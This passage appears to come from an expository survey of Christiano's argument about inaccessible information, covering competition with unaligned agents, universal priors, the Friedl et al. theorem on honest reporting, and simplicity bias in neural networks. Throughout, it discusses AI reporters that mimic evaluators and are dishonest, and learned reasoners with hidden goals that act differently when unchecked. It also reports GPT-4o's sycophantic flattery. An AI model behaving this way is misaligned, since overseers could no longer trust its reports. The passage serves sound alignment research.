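Most human concerns don't seem to work like this. People want others to be happy, and wouldn't settle for cameras recording smiling faces. They care about what happens in other people's minds, and may come to care about what happens inside computers. They want to reach correct moral conclusions, not just feel confident that they have. They also care about places and times too distant to observe.

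Some of these examples depend on disputed philosophical views. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts, for instance, need not worry about failing to discover them. The gap between appearance and reality is harder to dismiss because it arises even for ordinary wishes. A patient wants to be healthy, and a good test result matters only as evidence of health. In everyday life, a good result usually does mean good health, since few people have a reason to fake it. Christiano expects such indicators to be misleading more often if people cannot see much of what happens in the world, because the hidden activity could systematically distort them.

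Judging plans only by their very long-term results may not avoid the problem. People may need to reflect for a long time before they know what results they want, and a distant future could be so strange that even an accurate description would be hard to evaluate. Christiano concludes that people need some measure of how well things are going along the way, so they can ask which plan would leave them in an "actually good position next year".

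### What happens to a company that runs on tests

To show why accessible measures might not be enough, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, showing different versions of a product to different groups of customers and keeping the one that scores better. The company would use up every resource that its tests didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill. It would make no progress in research, struggle to hire, and get into trouble with regulators.

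In a hypothetical example, a company chooses between two redesigns. The first adds \$12 million to measured revenue but does \$7 million of damage to the code and to customers' goodwill. The second adds \$8 million and does \$1 million of damage. The first looks \$4 million better in a test that records only revenue, but the company would be \$2 million better off with the second. If the company keeps relying on such tests, each decision could look sensible, and its reported results will look excellent until the damage starts to reduce revenue.

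OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that evaluations before the launch had generally looked good and that A/B tests seemed to show users liked the new version. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the positive A/B results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

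That episode supports part of Christiano's analogy, because a favourable measurement outweighed a correct suspicion that nobody had quantified. But the flattery was accessible to users. They noticed it and complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update, but they wouldn't have complained about a flaw they couldn't recognise.

The analogy also leaves open how large the disadvantage would be. A company that neglects its code suffers most when its rivals maintain theirs. If all companies were equally unable to assess their code, they would all be worse off, but none would gain an advantage. Real managers avoid the imaginary company's problem by relying on their own and their employees' judgement about things that tests don't measure. Christiano's argument therefore requires that AI agents can use such judgement to pursue their own goals while people remain unable to have it used for theirs.

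He expects the relevant facts to become more important as AI systems take over more of the economy. Even in business, which society works hard to make measurable, a good assessment depends on what intellectual property is worth, how contracts bind the parties, and which relationships will prove useful. He thinks hidden facts matter even more in biology, cybersecurity and finance. People who look only at accessible results can accept a visible gain that causes a loss they don't see, such as a leaked secret or an alienated ally. Competitors can encourage these bad trades by hiding the losses.

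Refusing to act on anything one can't check also puts people at a disadvantage. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good. If they instead reject every proposal they don't understand, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

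### How an agent uses what it never reports

An AI needs a translator to describe a fact in words, but not to act on it. For example, developers might train an AI to buy parts for a manufacturer, using year-end profit as the training signal. The AI could form an internal state that tracks whether a supplier is close to bankruptcy, based on late deliveries, staff departures and changes in the tone of emails. When this state indicates that bankruptcy is likely, the AI moves orders to other suppliers, and profits go up. Training strengthens this behaviour even if nobody asks about the supplier and the AI never mentions bankruptcy.

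Christiano compares this kind of knowledge to intuition. A programmer may feel that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence for this except that similar feelings have usually been right. Christiano is less worried about scientific theories, which also earn trust by predicting well, because they are usually extremely simple. A large collection of intuitions is harder to inspect, and choosing among such collections by how well they fit the data starts to look like machine learning.

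A little notation shows where the disadvantage comes from. Let $z$ be everything an AI represents about its situation. Let $G$ be an accessible goal, such as profit in the accounts, and let $U$ be how well people are really doing. Two agents could have the same $z$ and choose their actions $a$ as follows:

$$a_G=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[G\mid z,a],\qquad a_U=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid z,a].$$

One agent picks the action with the highest expected $G$, and the other picks the action with the highest expected $U$, each using everything it knows. Developers can train the first agent because they can score $G$. To train the second the same way, they would have to score $U$, which depends on inaccessible facts.

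They have two obvious substitutes. One is to have the AI use all of $z$ to maximise an accessible proxy for $U$, and risk repeating the mistakes of the company that runs on A/B tests. The other is to accept only plans that people can judge from $x$, the part of $z$ that reaches them in a form they can use. This is safer, but it may give worse results, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid z,a]\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid x,a]\Big].$$

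On average, someone who can act on more information does at least as well as someone who can act on only part of it. They do equally well if the extra facts never change which action is best. Christiano's second condition is, in effect, that these facts often would change it.

### Why danger needs less than safety

His third condition requires a long-term goal that is accessible and that an agent can pursue better by accumulating influence. One candidate is total reward over the next fifty years, which a model might learn to predict by extending its predictions of total reward over the next fifty minutes. Even if that doesn't work, a model might be able to predict some other quantity over long periods because that quantity happens to be natural in its representation of the world. Such a quantity could serve as the goal even if nobody chose it or had a name for it.

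Human flourishing is one particular quantity, or a small family of them, and people need access to it. But an agent can become dangerous with any goal that rewards influence. Christiano calls this "the key asymmetry working against us".

Some invented numbers show how strong the asymmetry could be. Suppose there are fifty possible long-term goals and each has a 5% chance of being accessible, independently of the others. The chance that a particular one is accessible is 5%. The chance that at least one is accessible is

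$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all fifty goals depend on the same ability to predict the distant future, they may all become accessible together or not at all, and the probability could be as low as 5% for both. An accessible goal also does no harm until some system pursues it. Christiano set aside the question of whether anyone would want to build such a system, or might do so by accident, because it would require a longer discussion.

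### How a small disadvantage grows

Inaccessible facts don't have to ruin people for the disadvantage to matter. Suppose, with invented figures again, that two parties start with equal resources. One relies on plans that people can check, and its resources grow by 7% a year. The other uses everything its AI knows and grows by 10%. After $t$ years, the slower party's share of the total is

$$s(t)=\frac{1.07^t}{1.07^t+1.10^t}.$$

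After ten years, the slower party has 1.97 times what it started with and the faster one has 2.59 times, so the slower party's share has fallen from 50% to about 43%. It falls to about 30% after thirty years and 20% after fifty.

If the careful party instead gives up 30% of its resources once, at the start, and then grows as fast as its rival, its share drops to about 41% and stays there. After ten years this share is slightly smaller than the slower-growing party's, but after fifty years it is twice as large. For competitiveness, a method that takes many resources to set up may therefore be better than one that takes few but slows every later decision.

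The slower party in the example almost doubles its resources in a decade and could live well on them. But its falling share matters if the faster party can use its larger share to take the rest, or if both want something that can't grow, such as land or political control.

### Whether good proxies would be enough

Christiano mentioned the hope that people could manage with accessible proxies. AI systems might be able to justify most important conclusions by explicit deduction, or people might find measurable quantities that track what they value reasonably well. He doubted that this would last, but said he did not know how serious the problem would be or how early it would appear.

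Proxies work best when nobody searches hard for ways around them. Suppose one of a thousand plans improves a company's accounts by concealing a loss, and it scores higher than all the others. A manager who considers ten plans at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An AI that scores all thousand will always find it and choose it. The accounts may therefore be a good guide for the manager but mislead people who use the AI.

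Better auditing could catch that plan, and people would probably improve their proxies after each failure they discovered. This would work only as long as they discovered failures before those failures did lasting harm. OpenAI discovered its mistake with GPT-4o because the people affected could see it. Christiano's argument is about failures that show up late, or only in facts that nobody can check.

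### Keeping options open

Another reply is that people don't have to evaluate the distant future now. They can tell their AI systems to keep them safe, acquire resources, and leave humans in charge, then decide how to use their influence once they understand more. This is close to the strategy-stealing assumption itself, and it avoids much of the difficulty of defining flourishing.

But people would still need to know whether they have kept their options open. Suppose a user asks an AI to make money and keep him in control of the company it builds. He can see a share certificate with his name on it, but he may be unable to tell whether the shares give him any real power, whether the company's technology will be worth anything, or whether someone is manipulating him. A reader asked Christiano whether he had become more pessimistic about this approach. Christiano said he had not, but that the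 user's short-term interests also depend on how good the situation actually is, and that this judgement is inaccessible.

Another reader suggested measuring a person's resources by how well he could achieve a wide range of goals, on average. Someone who can do many unrelated things can probably also pursue his real aims. The reader admitted that this measure is inaccessible too, since it depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals he never will. Christiano agreed that measuring it would be progress, but thought it would leave out other things people need to protect, such as the integrity of their thinking.

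In discussion of the 2019 essay, a critic saw a tension between obeying people and competing on their behalf. The critic argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, will do worse than one that overrides them, and that rivals can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI trained to imitate a still more capable AI, whose valuation of resources would reflect everything that unaligned systems know, rather than an AI that follows narrow instructions such as "start a car company". This would answer the objection, but it assumes that developers could train the more capable AI to apply its knowledge to the user's interests, which inaccessible information puts in doubt.

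### Whether AI goals would be any easier to reach

The third condition may also be harder to meet than the asymmetry suggests. Fifty years is about half a million times as long as fifty minutes. Christiano doubts whether skill at short forecasts transfers to long ones, and that doubt applies equally to an agent pursuing its own goal. If long-term paperclip counts are as inaccessible as long-term flourishing, plan $A$ is no easier to find than plan $A^*$.

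He answers that models will do something when they face situations far outside their training. He thinks the best reason to expect them not to plan intelligently over long periods is that they lack the necessary knowledge and abilities. Once they have these, he thinks it's fairly likely that they will use them somehow, especially if developers search through many models.

This answer shows that some long-term behaviour will emerge, but a model could behave oddly in new situations without pursuing anything consistently enough to accumulate influence. Competition might produce that consistency, since systems that happen to gain influence have more effect on what happens next. Christiano doesn't show how often training would produce such a system. Of his three conditions, argument alone seems to support this one least.

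In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah draws a different conclusion from the possibility of transfer. He often thinks of solving alignment by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which works only if human reasoning stays reliable over long periods. He considers it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would have the same property. In that case, the main danger would be that an AI reasons well toward a goal that people don't share. This is the problem of intent alignment, getting an AI to try to do what its operators want.

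If Shah is right, inaccessible facts give hostile agents no special advantage, because an AI that wanted to help people could use those facts just as well. The main difficulty would then be producing such an AI. If developers train it on answers they can check, they face the earlier problem that an instrumental policy can score as well as an honest one. On Shah's view, the competitive argument therefore depends on the first of Christiano's two claims.

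### Law and bargaining

People could also try to stop anyone from deploying agents that pursue plans like $A$. Christiano lists this as one of two ways to avoid the problem, and it would work even if $A^*$ never became accessible.

How hard this would be depends on what the rivals want. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of destructive competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to accept an agreement it can trust. In the other kind, a "locust-like" agent only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to accept a deal that would slow it down, so the only remedy is to prevent or constrain the competition.

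An AI that wants paperclips belongs to the first group. It would rather share resources than waste them in a fight, so people could in principle bargain with it. But a bargain requires each side to know what the other is doing, and that information may also be inaccessible. Christiano's examples of inaccessible facts include what is really happening 5,000 miles away and whether one's computer is compromised. An inspector who can check only an AI system's reports or camera footage could certify that the other side is keeping an agreement it has already broken.

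Regulators can restrict things that are comparatively easy to observe, such as who operates large data centres, without judging any plan, an option that overseers of an AI's answers may lack. But regulators would also have to deal with people who mean no harm, since Christiano worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A law against dangerous agents helps only if someone can identify those agents, or if the law is broad enough to cover them along with harmless ones.

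### What access might cost

A reviewer of *Inaccessible Information* doubted that finding a way to make AI systems report what they know would remove the disadvantage. The reviewer thought that safety and performance probably have an inherent trade-off, so any such method would either allow a new kind of attack or reduce performance in a new way.

The reviewer illustrated this disadvantage with two existing proposals. In debate, AI systems argue opposing positions before a human judge. In one form of amplification, developers train an AI to imitate what a person would conclude after thinking about a problem for a set time. Both rely on accessible questions about people: what would convince the judge, or what the person would conclude. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can reason directly about paperclips, while a system built on either proposal has to pursue its goal by predicting what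 people would think. Even if the predictions never mislead the system, this extra step may make it less effective.

The reviewer didn't prove that every method must create such a disadvantage, and a disadvantage can be small enough to accept. In the growth example, a method that raised the careful party's growth rate from 7% to 9% a year would leave it with about 48% of the total after ten years instead of 43%, and about 39% after fifty years instead of 20%.

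Other disadvantages would remain even if the inaccessible information were easy to obtain. Carlsmith separates the difficulty of directing an AI towards good outcomes from disadvantages that come from having good values. An agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies. People may reject the most effective strategy because it causes suffering, and they have fragile bodies to protect, while their rivals may not. An honest reporter could tell people exactly what they would give up by rejecting a strategy, but it couldn't remove the resulting disadvantage.

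For this reason, some people look for a way to avoid competing indefinitely. The reviewer hoped for a period in which people have deployed superhuman aligned AI systems and nobody has yet deployed unaligned ones powerful enough to transform the world. People would use that time to build defences. A large head start could make the period long. If the slower party in the growth example began with 99% of all resources, the faster one would need about 166 years to draw level. The estimate assumes that the gap in growth rates never widens and that the faster party doesn't find a quicker way to take control. People would also have to judge whether their defences worked, and they couldn't check whether those defences would stop attacks they had never thought of.

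## Formal results on priors and honest reporting

Christiano's argument assumes that training favours simple models and cannot distinguish an honest reporter from an instrumental policy by their answers. Theorists have proved results about both assumptions, though under conditions that real training may not meet. The work on simplicity starts from an idealised learner that nobody can run.

### What a universal prior guarantees

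A universal prior gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program could describe. Let $x$ be a sequence of observations, written as zeros and ones, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that the prior gives it. $P$ is universal if, for every computable rival $Q$, there is a constant $c>0$ such that

$$P(x)\ \ge\ c\,Q(x)\quad\text{for every sequence }x.$$

The constant can differ for each $Q$ but can't depend on $x$. This property, called dominance, means that however long the sequence gets, $P$'s probability for it can fall below $Q$'s by at most a fixed factor. The best-known universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats the data as the output of a randomly chosen program, so data that a short program can produce are more probable.

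Dominance is easy to obtain on paper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a general construction. List the rivals as $Q_1, Q_2,\dots$, give each a positive weight $w_i$ so that the weights sum to at most 1, and let $P(x)=\sum_i w_iQ_i(x)$. No term in the sum is negative, so $P(x)\ge w_iQ_i(x)$, and $w_i$ serves as the constant. Now charge each predictor $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The inequality becomes

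$$-\log_2 P(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 Q_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i},$$

so the universal predictor's total loss is never more than $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits above its rival's.

This guarantee is strong when data are plentiful. Suppose the rival needs a 10,000-bit program and has weight $2^{-10{,}000}$. Over a million yes-or-no observations, the universal predictor loses on average at most 0.01 bits more per observation than the rival. Over 500 observations the same bound is useless, because it allows 10,000 extra bits of loss, while assigning 50% to every answer loses only 500. The bound would hold even if the rival got every answer right and the universal predictor did no better than chance.

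The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. Sterkenburg points out that, for a sequence fixed in advance, two universal priors can disagree by any factor, depending on the languages used to define them. The average disagreement per symbol shrinks only as the sequence grows.

Inaccessible questions raise a further difficulty because the inequality applies only to what the learner eventually observes. In the earlier example, an honest reporter started 1,800 bits behind a human simulator. Dominance ensures that the reporter has some weight and would overtake the simulator after enough correct labels on questions where the two disagree. But if nobody can check those questions, the learner never gets those labels, and the ratio of the two weights stays at its prior value.

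No real system has the full guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can generate a binary sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting a symbol to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. Every neural network is a computable predictor, so each has blind spots of this kind.

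Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. A universal predictor succeeds because of dominance, which any set of positive weights provides, whether or not shorter programs get more weight. So the theory doesn't show that a good learner must prefer short descriptions. Whether neural networks do prefer them is an empirical question.

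### Direct and indirect specification

In a later essay, Christiano used universal priors to argue that a learner may reach its conclusions by a roundabout route. He imagined a terrible programming language in which a program does nothing interesting unless every character appears ten times in a row. The prior based on this language is still universal, since the repetition only makes the constant $c$ smaller.

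Suppose that the best explanation of some data is a program that would take 1,000 characters in an ordinary language. Written directly in the terrible language, it takes 10,000. But one could first write an interpreter, a program that reads and runs ordinary code. If the interpreter is 200 characters long, it takes 2,000 characters in the terrible language, and the explanation can then follow in its ordinary 1,000 characters, for a total of 3,000. With a two-character alphabet, a random draw would favour the indirect version by $2^{7000}$ to 1. For a program of $n$ ordinary characters, the two routes cost the same when

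$$10n=2000+n,\qquad n=\frac{2000}{9}\approx 222.$$

In the terrible language, any longer program takes less code if it is written in the better language and run through an interpreter. A prior based on the terrible language would therefore act like a prior based on the better one on most interesting data.

Christiano thinks that ordinary programming languages have a similar defect, because drawing a program at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could still do better by thinking. It could set aside every hypothesis that fails to explain why it exists, or on which nothing it does matters, and this would raise the probability of those that remain. The shortest route to good predictions might then be to describe such an agent and let it do the predicting. If describing the world directly takes $K$ bits, describing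 the agent takes $a$, and describing the world under the agent's own prior takes $K'$, the indirect route is shorter when

$$a+K'<K.$$

Nobody has proved that this holds for realistic data. It depends on how many bits it takes to describe an agent and how many bits its reasoning saves, and nobody has estimated either. Christiano found the argument about Solomonoff's prior fairly convincing but expected its strangeness to put most readers off. Neural networks also have limited computation for each prediction, so a reasoner with a short description might take too long to run.

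Even if networks do have the wrong prior, this isn't obviously dangerous, because aligned and unaligned systems would be built from the same networks. One of Christiano's two concerns is that the mismatch may do more damage on some questions than on others. A learned reasoner that aims at "good predictions" may generalise badly to the questions people care about, which agents that need only simpler quantities don't need to answer. This would explain the competitive disadvantage described in the previous section.

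The other concern is that the learned reasoner may have goals of its own. Many goals give an agent a reason to predict well while someone is scoring it, and some of them may be easier to describe than "predict well". Such an agent could behave quite differently once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano considered both problems serious in theory but was unsure how much they would matter in practice. He preferred to address them by starting from a prior good enough that no reasoner inside the system could predictably beat it, which led to his proposal for learning the prior.

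### A formal model of the reporting problem

The theory of universal priors does not define honesty. Friedl and colleagues define it using causal influence diagrams, which represent a situation as variables joined by arrows. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what an agent chooses, and utility variables describe what is rewarded in training. An arrow from one chance variable to another means that the first influences the second, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing.

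The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question $Q$ and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and chooses an answer $D$. Whether the sun was shining, $Y$, affects these measurements, but the report doesn't mention it. A variable is observable for an agent if an arrow runs from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. Temperature is therefore observable for the weather system and sunshine is latent, though the system may be able to infer it.

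Sunshine is latent for the developers too, if they have only the same reports. They can't reward an answer for matching the actual sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility $U$. Friedl and colleagues use "latent knowledge" to mean knowledge of what is latent for the people asking. The system may know more because it has extra information or makes better use of the same information. In another of their examples, a drone and its operator both receive the drone's laser measurements, but only the drone can turn them into the shapes of nearby objects.

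The diagram also describes what happens when conditions change. For example, temperatures might average 10°C in the training reports and 20°C in reports from a hotter country, while the causal links between the variables stay the same. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policy it would follow under each possible change, and call it robustly capable if that policy is always the best available. Suppose the wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" every day, the system learns of this, and its answers are scored against a second station. A robustly capable system would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements and from how windy the place usually is.

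### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, so that $D=Y$. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess. Writing $o$ for what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ for probabilities in its own model of the world, the answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

A weather system that infers sunshine from a warm, dry day will sometimes be wrong, and its answer will then be honest but not truthful. An agent can also be honestly wrong because its model is bad. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call in good faith.

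They prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations leave only one possible value of $Y$. Their proof shows that this demanding condition is no stronger than requiring that the agent's best possible guess almost never be wrong. Three weather readings would hardly settle whether the sun was out, so the result wouldn't cover sunshine unless the reports contained more information.

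The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. It shows that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of it. If the agent's reward is never more than $\delta$ below the best policy's, the errors in its probabilities are at most $C\delta$ for some constant $C$. The correct model gives the true value of $Y$ a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least $1-C\delta$. When $\delta$ is below $1/(2C)$, that probability is more than half, so the true value must be the agent's best guess. If $C$ were 20, for instance, a loss of less than 0.025 would be enough.

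This holds for almost all environments with one decision and one utility, provided that no single policy is best under all conditions and that the agent's answer affects only its reward. The second requirement excludes many useful AI systems, because their forecasts change what people do.

A simpler argument for rewarding true answers doesn't require certainty. An agent that wants points and earns one for each true answer does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. Developers hope for this when they train on questions they can check. The argument fails if the person awarding the points can be wrong.

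### The impossibility theorem

To model that person, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess $E$ about the right answer and rewards the agent for matching it. They call an agent that always gives that guess an "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator to any checking process.

Suppose the developers of the weather system judge sunshine by temperature alone. On 50 of 1,000 training days it was warm but overcast, which the system could tell from the heavy rainfall, but the developers marked "sunny" as correct. An honest system scores 950 and an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. This illustrates Christiano's earlier point about predictable labelling errors. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

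Their main theorem covers the case where training goes perfectly. Suppose every warm training day was sunny. The developers' rule is then right on all 1,000 days, and both systems get full marks. The developers then use the system in a country where 400 of the next 1,000 warm days are overcast, again with enough rain to show that they are. The honest system reports the overcast days correctly. The simulator calls all 1,000 days sunny and is right on 600 of them.

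The proof compares two possible goals:

$$U=1\ \text{if }D\text{ is the best guess about }Y,\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{if }D=E.$$

If the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, the same policies are best for both $U$ and $\tilde U$ during training. An agent that excels at pursuing $\tilde U$ under all conditions then looks exactly like a capable agent that pursues $U$ during training. If a training strategy might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it might produce this one. When conditions change so that the evaluator makes mistakes, this agent repeats them.

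The paper's abstract states the conclusion for all feedback that depends only on behaviour, but the formal theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions. Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, training may output either of two such agents. Feedback on behaviour gives both agents the same score, but gradient descent could still reach one of them far more often. The proof is short because much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption of indifference, and it leaves open whether any actual training method is indifferent.

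Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The agent and the developers use the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator's guesses come from a correct model of the world. These assumptions remove the mismatch between human and machine concepts, which Christiano and colleagues had treated as a central difficulty. The theorem shows that even solving this translation problem would not make a guarantee possible for an indifferent strategy.

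Friedl and colleagues also explain why economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information don't carry over to training AI systems. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because their preferences are already fixed and the winner gets the object. Training, by contrast, has to shape what the AI system aims for, so that it will answer honestly later, when no reward depends on the answer.

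### What the theorem leaves open

Developers could give feedback based on the model's internal computations. The honest system and the simulator give the same answers on all 1,000 training days, but the honest system may compute them from the sky and the simulator from the developers' rule, so this feedback could separate them. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. But it depends on the developers interpreting the computations correctly, and the earlier counterexamples included a reporter that passed a test of this kind without being honest.

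Developers could also look for training methods that favour some capable agents over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes one candidate. Developers train a language model under evaluators of different quality and tell it which standard applies. At deployment, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. For the weather system, this might mean training on verdicts from both a novice and an experienced forecaster, then asking for the verdict of someone who had seen the sky. Developers would hope that the model can partly predict what a better evaluator would notice. But the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so two models could match every evaluator they were trained on and still differ about the ideal one. Success would depend on which extrapolation training is more likely to produce.

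The theorem also concerns certainty, so a method that produced an honest system 99 times in 100 would be consistent with it. If failures were independent, developers could train three systems and use the majority answer, and the chance that at least two were dishonest would be about 0.03%. But three systems trained in the same way share a prior, and if that prior favours simulators, all three may give the same wrong answer. Estimating the chance of honesty therefore requires knowing which functions neural networks tend to learn.

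### Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

There is good evidence that neural networks favor simple functions, at least for small networks that start from random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, treat a network as having a prior over functions. The prior probability of a function is the chance that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes it.

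The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* studies functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3\times10^{38}$. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote out its 128 answers in order and checked how well a standard method could compress the string. They used this measure in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, because no algorithm can calculate that length in general.

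Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel:

$$2^K\times 2^{-K}=1.$$

A random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though nearly all functions are complex.

The researchers then tested whether this bias explains why networks generalise. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other half. Networks with the usual bias did well when the target function was simple. The researchers then weakened the bias by starting from more widely spread weights, and the networks did significantly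 worse on simple targets. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times (roughly 83 bits) as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions.

Training did not override the prior in these experiments, though in principle it could have. Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the measured prior with the training data and predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions found by gradient-based training. On two standard image datasets, weakening the bias again led to worse generalisation, though those networks were too large for the full calculation.

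Later work reports a bias in the same direction. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that randomly chosen weights overwhelmingly produce simple functions. It adds that, when the target is simple, one of the first few randomly drawn networks may fit the training data.

A different line of work concerns the size of a network's weights. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can in principle run any program. If the weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$, the smallest network that computes a function $f$ satisfies

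$$\frac{\text{smallest weight norm}}{\delta^p}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)},$$

where the norm adds up the weights' sizes, each raised to the power $p$, and the two sides approach the same value as $K(f)$ grows. A function whose shortest program has about a million bits would need a norm equivalent to about 50,000 of the smallest possible weights. Each weight accounts for about 20 bits because its position in the network also carries information.

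Musat's result comes closest of these results to Christiano's assumption because it links a common training technique to program length in the strict sense. But it describes only the best possible solution and doesn't show that training finds it. Musat also studied very large looped networks with independently drawn random weights, and found that either networks with small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces output. A preference for small weights therefore doesn't automatically give this kind of network a prior like Solomonoff's.

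### Short programs that are hard to learn

Some functions have very short programs but are hard for gradient descent to find. One is parity, which is whether an odd number of certain inputs are on. If five of 40 inputs matter, there are 658,008 ways to choose the five, so specifying them takes only about 19 bits. But knowing the values of any four doesn't help predict the answer, because the fifth can always reverse it. A network that has found four of the inputs gets no more reward than one that has found none, so gradient descent has little to guide it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn noisy parity functions, traces this explanation to Abbe and colleagues, who found that networks learn such functions much more easily when the parts are informative on their own.

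The same difficulty could affect either kind of reporter. Honest reporting would be easy to learn if a rough translation of the model's knowledge already improved its answers and each refinement improved them further, but hard if the translator helped only once it was complete. This also applies to simulating an evaluator, and which of the two is easier to learn can't be judged from the number of bits in each program.

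A strong preference for simplicity can also make networks ignore real evidence. *Sometimes less is more* describes research in which transformers had such an extreme preference for simplicity that the researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from. If an honest reporter and a simulator disagree on only a few labels in a thousand, a network might treat those labels as noise, whether they match the honest reporter or the simulator.

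The experiments by Mingard and colleagues also differ slightly from Christiano's argument in what they measure. They compress a list of answers, while he compares the machinery that produces the answers. For scenes in which a thief has left no visible trace, a human simulator always outputs "safe", so its list compresses to almost nothing. The true answers vary with what the thief did, so their compressed list is longer, even if a translator inside the model could read them off easily.

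Their finding that a large number of versions can offset the simplicity of one also matters here. The earlier bit example compared one simulator with one honest reporter, but there may be many versions of each. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, $2^{100}$ different simulators of 300 bits are together as probable as one of 200 bits. Simulated observers can differ in how careful they are and what they know, so there could be a great many of them. Honest reporters can also differ in wording and level of detail, and nobody has counted either group.

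### Simplicity after pretraining

These results and the argument differ most in where training starts. Developers would train a reporter by starting with a model that had already learned from a huge amount of text or video, rather than from random weights. The relevant measure is then how much has to be added to the existing model. This can be written as $K(f\mid\theta_0)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ when given the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For example, a program that gives the boiling points of ten thousand compounds is long on its own but very short if it can look them up in a handbook.

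Musat mentions a similar proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure simplicity relative to all existing information. This would also reduce the arbitrariness in choosing a programming language, because the existing information would partly determine what counts as simple. Christiano's comparison was already relative in this sense, because he counted what each policy would add to a system that could predict well.

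Even this relative measure isn't the same as ease of learning. Further training adjusts the existing weights in small steps, so a short program might be hard to learn if it requires many coordinated changes with no benefit until the last. A behaviour with a long description might be easy to train if the model already shows it in some contexts and only has to show it more often. This may be true of honest reporting in language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier findings that they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve as models grow. But language models have also been trained extensively to write what a particular person would say, so that behaviour may be easy to train too.

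Mingard and colleagues warn against extending their results this far. They think that simplicity plays an important part in systems such as GPT-4, but that much of the recent progress probably comes from other biases. Neither their experiments nor Musat's theorem compares policies that start from a pretrained model. To find out whether further training favours honest reporting or simulation, researchers would have to train such a model on questions where the two give the same answers, then test it on questions where they differ.

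## Experiments on transfer from checkable to uncheckable questions

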